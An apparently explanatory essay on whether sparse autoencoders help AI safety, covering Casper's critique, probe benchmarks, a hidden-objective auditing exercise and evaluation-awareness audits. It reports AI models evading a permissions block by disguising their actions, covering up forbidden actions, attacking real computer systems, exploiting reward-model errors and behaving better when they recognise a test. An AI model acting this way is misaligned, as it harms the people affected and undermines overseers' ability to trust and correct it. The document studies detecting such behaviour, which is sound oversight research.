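The researchers hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", a way to check whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in use. Such a test is only useful if the features keep their meaning in situations unlike the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues saw two encouraging signs:

1. The SAEs had trained only on activations from text, yet their features also responded sensibly to images.
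2. Features often responded to both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete examples of it. The vulnerability feature, for instance, fires on articles about security flaws and on code that contains one.

If the second pattern holds generally, an SAE might learn to recognize a dangerous behavior from text that merely discusses it. This would be very useful for behaviors too rare or dangerous to collect examples of.

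Mowshowitz was encouraged by the transfer to images but didn't think the link between abstract and concrete cases was obviously good news. A feature that responds to both kinds of case doesn't distinguish between them, so a monitor based on the backdoor feature might raise an alarm when a student asks what a backdoor is. The concrete cases were also things Sonnet read, such as flawed code. A monitor for deception would have to detect when Sonnet itself was deceiving someone, and none of these examples tests that. The researchers themselves called both observations, the transfer and the link, very preliminary.

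### The questions left for later work

Rather than ask which safety-relevant features exist, the researchers wanted to know when they are active. They proposed to study which features are active when:

- Claude processes tokens that stand for its own identity
- someone asks about its goals and values, or about its subjective experience
- someone uses a jailbreak on it
- developers have trained it as a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears

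The researchers also wanted to know whether features could reveal that finetuning had made bad behavior more likely, and which features must be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on weapons of mass destruction. The paper gives hypothetical examples of claims that such research might eventually support. One is that Claude's self-identity includes trace amounts of identification with violent fictional AIs. Another is that suppressing certain features provides high assurance that Claude will not help with such weapons. The researchers said that they and others should be careful about making such strong claims.

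Anthropic later looked at which features were active during real misbehavior. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, describes rare episodes in which earlier versions of the model tried to get around restrictions. In one, the model acknowledged that a block on its permissions was appropriate, then tried to evade it by disguising what it was doing. Features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes. Anthropic concluded that the model was aware its actions were deceptive, even where its written reasoning left this unclear. This is closer to the use hoped for in the 2024 paper than the forgetting experiment was, because the features were active during the model's own deceptive behavior. But the conclusion still depends on the features' labels, and a feature for concealment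 might also be active when a model is only thinking about concealment.

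## Whether the work has helped safety

Templeton and colleagues said only that their features might be useful for safety. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper wanted evidence that sparse autoencoders could do a practical job better than existing tools. He had described what that evidence might look like before the Sonnet paper came out.

### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, Casper made ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper and gave each a probability. He went back over them in *EIS XIII* (2024) on 21 May, the day the paper appeared. The prediction market page Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* has their full wording, shortened here:

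| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates latents and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers pick some interpretable latents and turn them up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finetuning a model through its SAE in a way that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model running through its SAE loses unforeseen harmful abilities | 20% | No |
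| Finding and fixing a harmful behavior that the SAE's training data included | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not include | 5% | No |
| Using an SAE to flag abnormal inputs or failures | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that disturbs the SAE's latents | 10% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits to the model, not ones picked because a latent suited them | 5% | No |

Casper credited the paper with the third item because of its experiments on safety-relevant features. He expected the first three items because they had all happened in earlier interpretability research. The other seven were closer to what an engineer would need, and for several he wanted the SAE to beat a simpler alternative, such as screening the training data or using a non-sparse autoencoder.

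He scored the paper by giving it $1-p$ points for each thing it did and $-p$ points for each thing it did not do, where $p$ is his probability:

$$(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20) - (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = -0.74$$

Casper's score for the paper is the number of items achieved (3) minus the number he expected (3.74). The score is weak evidence for his conclusion that the paper underperformed. If the items were independent, his probabilities gave about a one in three chance that none of the last seven would happen. A paper that achieved every item he thought likely and no others would have got the same score.

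His main complaint, which doesn't depend on the score, was that Anthropic kept publishing illustrative examples and "streetlight" demonstrations, in which researchers choose a task because they already know their tool works on it. The paper didn't show that SAEs were competitive with other methods at finding or fixing a fault. The comparison with older steering vectors came closest, but it covered only cases where feature steering had already worked.

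Traders in the Manifold market bet on whether anyone would publicly accomplish at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet. The market's creator presumed that no one had, invited objections and resolved it as "no".

### The charge of safety washing

Casper also began to worry that Anthropic's approach might be better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work. Safety washing means presenting work as safety research to win credit it hasn't earned. He objected to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and pointed out that the paper left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which a unit seems to have a clear meaning until someone looks at other text. Anthropic did not submit its interpretability work for peer review, which might have caught such problems. The company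 and its staff promoted each paper heavily, and a *New York Times* article accompanied this one.

Casper thought the publicity had consequences. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament, and President Biden in a letter with several co-signers, that recent advances had "resolved" the difficulty of understanding how AI models work. Casper was already discussing such claims on the day the Sonnet paper came out, so they must have been responses to earlier work.

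Several people who replied to Casper's post thought this part was unfair. Anthropic's team had said clearly that interpretability was far from solved, both in the *New York Times* and in the paper's section on the team's inability to evaluate its features. One commenter blamed the investors, saying they were lying to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic. Two people connected with the letter to Biden, John Carmack and Martin Casado, later admitted that the claim was false. Casper agreed that these points were basically fair, but still thought sweeping headline claims had probably contributed to the misconception. Another commenter thought it was somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, though perhaps not worth the effort.

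The replies also defended the research itself. Nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large model, and one commenter could imagine people predicting that they would work better there or worse. The commenter added that independent researchers can run some of the experiments Casper wanted but "can't run the scaling experiment". This is a strong reply, because the scaling experiment required a commercial model's activations and a great deal of compute, and if it had failed, most of Casper's list would have been pointless for the models that matter most. It is a weaker excuse for leaving out the other experiments. Anthropic released neither Sonnet nor its dictionaries, so outsiders could run those experiments only on other models.

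Other commenters agreed with Casper that public excitement about the paper went beyond what its results justified. One wrote that people on Twitter systematically overrated the results and their importance, as they had with the team's earlier work, and that the team could do more to prevent this. The commenter considered such overrating an especially bad sign in a field that aims to test for subtle and dangerous failures. The same person doubted that researchers could rule out deception by listing all of a model's features, saying this would probably require much more precise results than anyone had.

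One reader examined a feature for existential risk from AI in Anthropic's feature browser and found that some of its weakest activations were on text clearly about the topic, so a monitor would have to treat any activation above zero as an alarm to catch such text. The reader also suspected that the feature missed many relevant passages. Anthropic found this problem in other features when it tested their sensitivity two months later.

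Another dispute was over whether the steering experiments counted as practical. A commenter suggested that steering with features nobody had to specify in advance might avoid some failures of training on human feedback. Casper wanted researchers to take a fixed list of edits from someone else's paper and test whether SAEs could make them. He conceded that a fair comparison would be hard to design, because training a dictionary takes so much compute before anyone can make an edit.

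The commenter who had brought up the scaling experiment said they would be more likely to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing the robustness of its approach within a year. Anthropic published its quantitative steering study five months later, but it found side effects and no clear advantage over prompts. Casper's suspicion about motives is hard to test experimentally, but other groups could answer his question about practical value using open models. He did not think SAE research was misguided.

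### Probes on 113 datasets

A natural test is detection. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a prompt involves some concept. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b$$

Researchers learn the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from labeled examples. A probe needs no dictionary and takes little compute to train. An SAE probe is the same kind of classifier, but its inputs are the activations of a few latents. If those latents correspond to real concepts, the SAE probe should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training examples, and so should do better when examples are scarce or misleading.

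*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks ranging from recognizing front-page headlines to deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries from Gemma Scope. For each task, the researchers trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.

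A researcher who tries many SAE probes and reports the best score on the test data will overestimate how well they work, because some probes score well by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five standard methods who picks whichever does best on separate validation data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the quiver improved the practitioner's final results.

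They measured results by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they varied three of them:

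- The number of training examples ranged from 2 to 1,024.
- The share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%.
- The share of wrong labels ranged from 0 to 50%. Here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the standard linear probe, because wrong labels would also have corrupted the validation data.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting.

They also did worse in most of the eight tests where the new examples differed systematically from the training data. In one test, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the bridge's name in every language that Anthropic showed. Features in a larger model may be more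 abstract, but Anthropic also hand-picked the bridge example.

### How a better baseline removed the advantage

Anthropic had reported a more favorable result in October 2024. In its study of prompts about biological misuse, classifiers built on SAE features did slightly better than those built on raw activations. Anthropic's classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues looked only at the last token.

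When Kantamneni and colleagues tried Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But they suspected that Anthropic's comparison was unfair to raw activations. Taking the highest value makes sense for a latent, which is meant to represent one concept, but little sense for a single coordinate of the residual stream, which has no special meaning.

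They therefore built a stronger baseline, a probe that learns one direction for selecting tokens and another for detecting the relevant information in them. With this probe in the comparison, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's dataset may have been among the minority on which SAEs help, but nobody outside the company could check.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe this as a pattern in their forum post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*. They repeatedly believed promising results for SAEs that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had "really wanted SAEs to win", so bias against the method is an unlikely explanation.

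They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the same tasks. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction had improved over those years.

Probing is only one kind of task, though, and we would expect dictionaries to help more with others. A probe starts with labeled examples of a known concept, whereas a dictionary is appealing because it might find a concept nobody thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues note that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

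### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope and invested heavily in SAEs, published the results of a narrower test that was closer to real safety work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make some useful task easier.

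Smith and colleagues trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even when the request included a jailbreak. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The most important test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data.

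They made this test difficult by putting some harmful prompts inside role-play and including alarming text in some harmless ones. Those harmless prompts only asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words, so a probe that only detected dangerous vocabulary would fail.

The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new prompts. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training examples. A probe combining about 20 latents fitted those examples well but did less well on the new prompts. The team had predicted the opposite, that an SAE probe with few inputs would generalize better.

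Smith and colleagues suspected that their dictionaries lacked features specific to conversations because they had trained them on ordinary text, a limitation the Sonnet dictionaries share. They then trained their dictionaries further on conversations with the model, but this closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment showed that part of the problem was information the dictionaries leave out. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar kinds of prompts, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations. On the new prompts, with the original Gemma Scope dictionaries, it was 0.048 lower. That left an AUC of about 0.95, which means the probe ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in roughly one pair out of 20, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on the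 original activations. The reconstruction error must therefore have contained information about harmful intent that mattered most in unfamiliar cases.

Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the failure was due to the SAEs. "Harmful intent" may depend on too many things for a small set of concepts to capture, in which case even an ideal dictionary would do poorly. Or the model may represent it simply, but the SAE may learn it badly or miss part of it. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true.

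Other results also led the team to change direction. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than existing methods at steering and at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Removing such knowledge resembles the fix that Casper had considered the most likely of his seven harder items. Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The clear successes mostly involved niche tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a code for matching text patterns. The team reasoned that compelling uses would be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

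The group therefore gave basic SAE research a lower priority. It speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in SAEs, and it no longer expected them to transform interpretability. But it said SAEs were not useless and that it would keep them as one tool among several. The two probing studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and each relied on Gemma Scope. Both studies indicate that developers could already use linear probes to monitor models for some unsafe behavior at little expense.

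### Finding mistakes in data

SAEs did help both groups in one way, by exposing faults in the datasets. Smith and colleagues found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting them without learning anything about harm.

The team corrected this before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE. Without the correction, the probe might have learned the same false clue and done worse on new prompts. The headline result therefore slightly understates how useful SAEs are in a researcher's whole workflow, though not how well they work as detectors.

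Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI writing. One latent separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts usually ended with a period, while the human ones more often ended with a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It was also most active on punctuation, so they could have found the fault without an SAE.

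Their best case for SAEs came from a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar repeatedly differed from the labels, and was often correct when it did. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. The standard probe could also find such errors, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences, presumably because a classifier with one input has less room to learn the mistakes in its training labels. The two were about equally accurate over the whole set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

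In practice, the advantage was convenience. Public websites already label the latents of open models, so a researcher can immediately read a list of possible clues, whereas a single probe mixes them together. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the dictionary doesn't have to belong to the model under study, because the aim is to learn about the data.

### The search for a hidden objective

A harder test is to give investigators a flawed model without telling them what the flaw is. Anthropic published the results of such a test in March 2025. Its researchers first taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, so it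 appeared to have learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

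The exercise was much closer than a probing benchmark to the use Templeton and colleagues had hoped for, because nobody gave the teams labeled examples of the problem. SAEs helped investigators find something they had not known to look for. But the exercise does not show that the SAEs were necessary. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents describing the errors the model had learned to exploit. When Anthropic examined the methods separately, searching the training data by meaning was a good substitute for the SAE.

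A real hidden objective might leave no such documents, which would make searching the data less useful. The exercise could not test this because it involved one model whose makers had deliberately given it the objective.

### Dictionary features in system cards

From 2025, Anthropic also used interpretability on models it was preparing to release and described the results in the models' system cards. A prominent case was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests for misaligned behavior, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behavior might have been partly a response to the test.

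Anthropic's researchers looked for SAE features that had become more active on such tests over the course of training, and found some related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed internal representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, which suggests that recognizing the tests had improved its results. The researchers could not have measured this effect by reading the model's answers alone. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda listed the work among the cases that had influenced his thinking about what Google DeepMind's team should do.

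The case is better evidence of usefulness than the examples in the 2024 paper, because the answer affected how far people could trust a safety test of a real product. It is less clear that a dictionary was needed. Researchers who already know they want to suppress the idea of a test can also build a steering vector from contrasting examples. The dictionary's particular contribution was to suggest which internal changes to examine. Much the same applies to the features for concealment that Anthropic found active in Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

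By November 2026, the process had become more systematic. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

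This makes the inside of the model part of a routine safety assessment, but cheema identifies an important gap. The score measures how often awareness of a test affects a choice, but not whether it makes the choice better or worse, or by how much. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 was an attempt to measure that. The newer audits also can't be credited entirely to dictionaries, because Anthropic had developed other interpretability tools by then.

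### Alternatives to dictionaries

One of those tools produces sentences instead of a list of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the language model, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, but the information has to pass through text that a person can read. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, had also co-led the study of 113 datasets.

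Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods. They also ran an automated version of the hidden-objective exercise. AI agents with the new tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. Access to that data was the main confounding factor in the 2025 exercise.

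Readable descriptions can still be wrong, and the training does not directly reward faithful ones. A fluent explanation may also be more persuasive than a list of latents with rough labels. The abstract of the Sonnet paper's May 2026 version acknowledges that Anthropic had not solved this problem for dictionaries either.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap tested ordinary MLP neurons, the units that dictionaries were supposed to replace, as safety tools in open models. They selected neurons by what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream, without training a dictionary or using labeled examples.

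The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. These results weaken the practical case for dictionaries, which rests partly on the assumption that neurons are too muddled to use. They are consistent with the earlier finding that a typical neuron is harder to interpret than a typical feature, because someone who can choose among all of a model's neurons needs only a few good ones.

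Work on SAEs continued nonetheless. In June 2026, Anthropic published a note on SAEs that average a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation. Participants in its fellowship program wrote the note, and they describe SAEs as a valuable tool.

### The interpretability team's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the Sonnet paper, explained why Anthropic's team had turned toward work with nearer-term safety benefits. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey said that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If developers can learn less from what a model writes, they have more need to inspect its activations.

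The other pressure came from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, which its output may not reveal. Lindsey's team had put significant effort into these investigations. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

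These are close to the practical tasks Casper asked for in 2024. They give developers a strong reason to look inside models, but no particular reason to use a sparse dictionary to do so.
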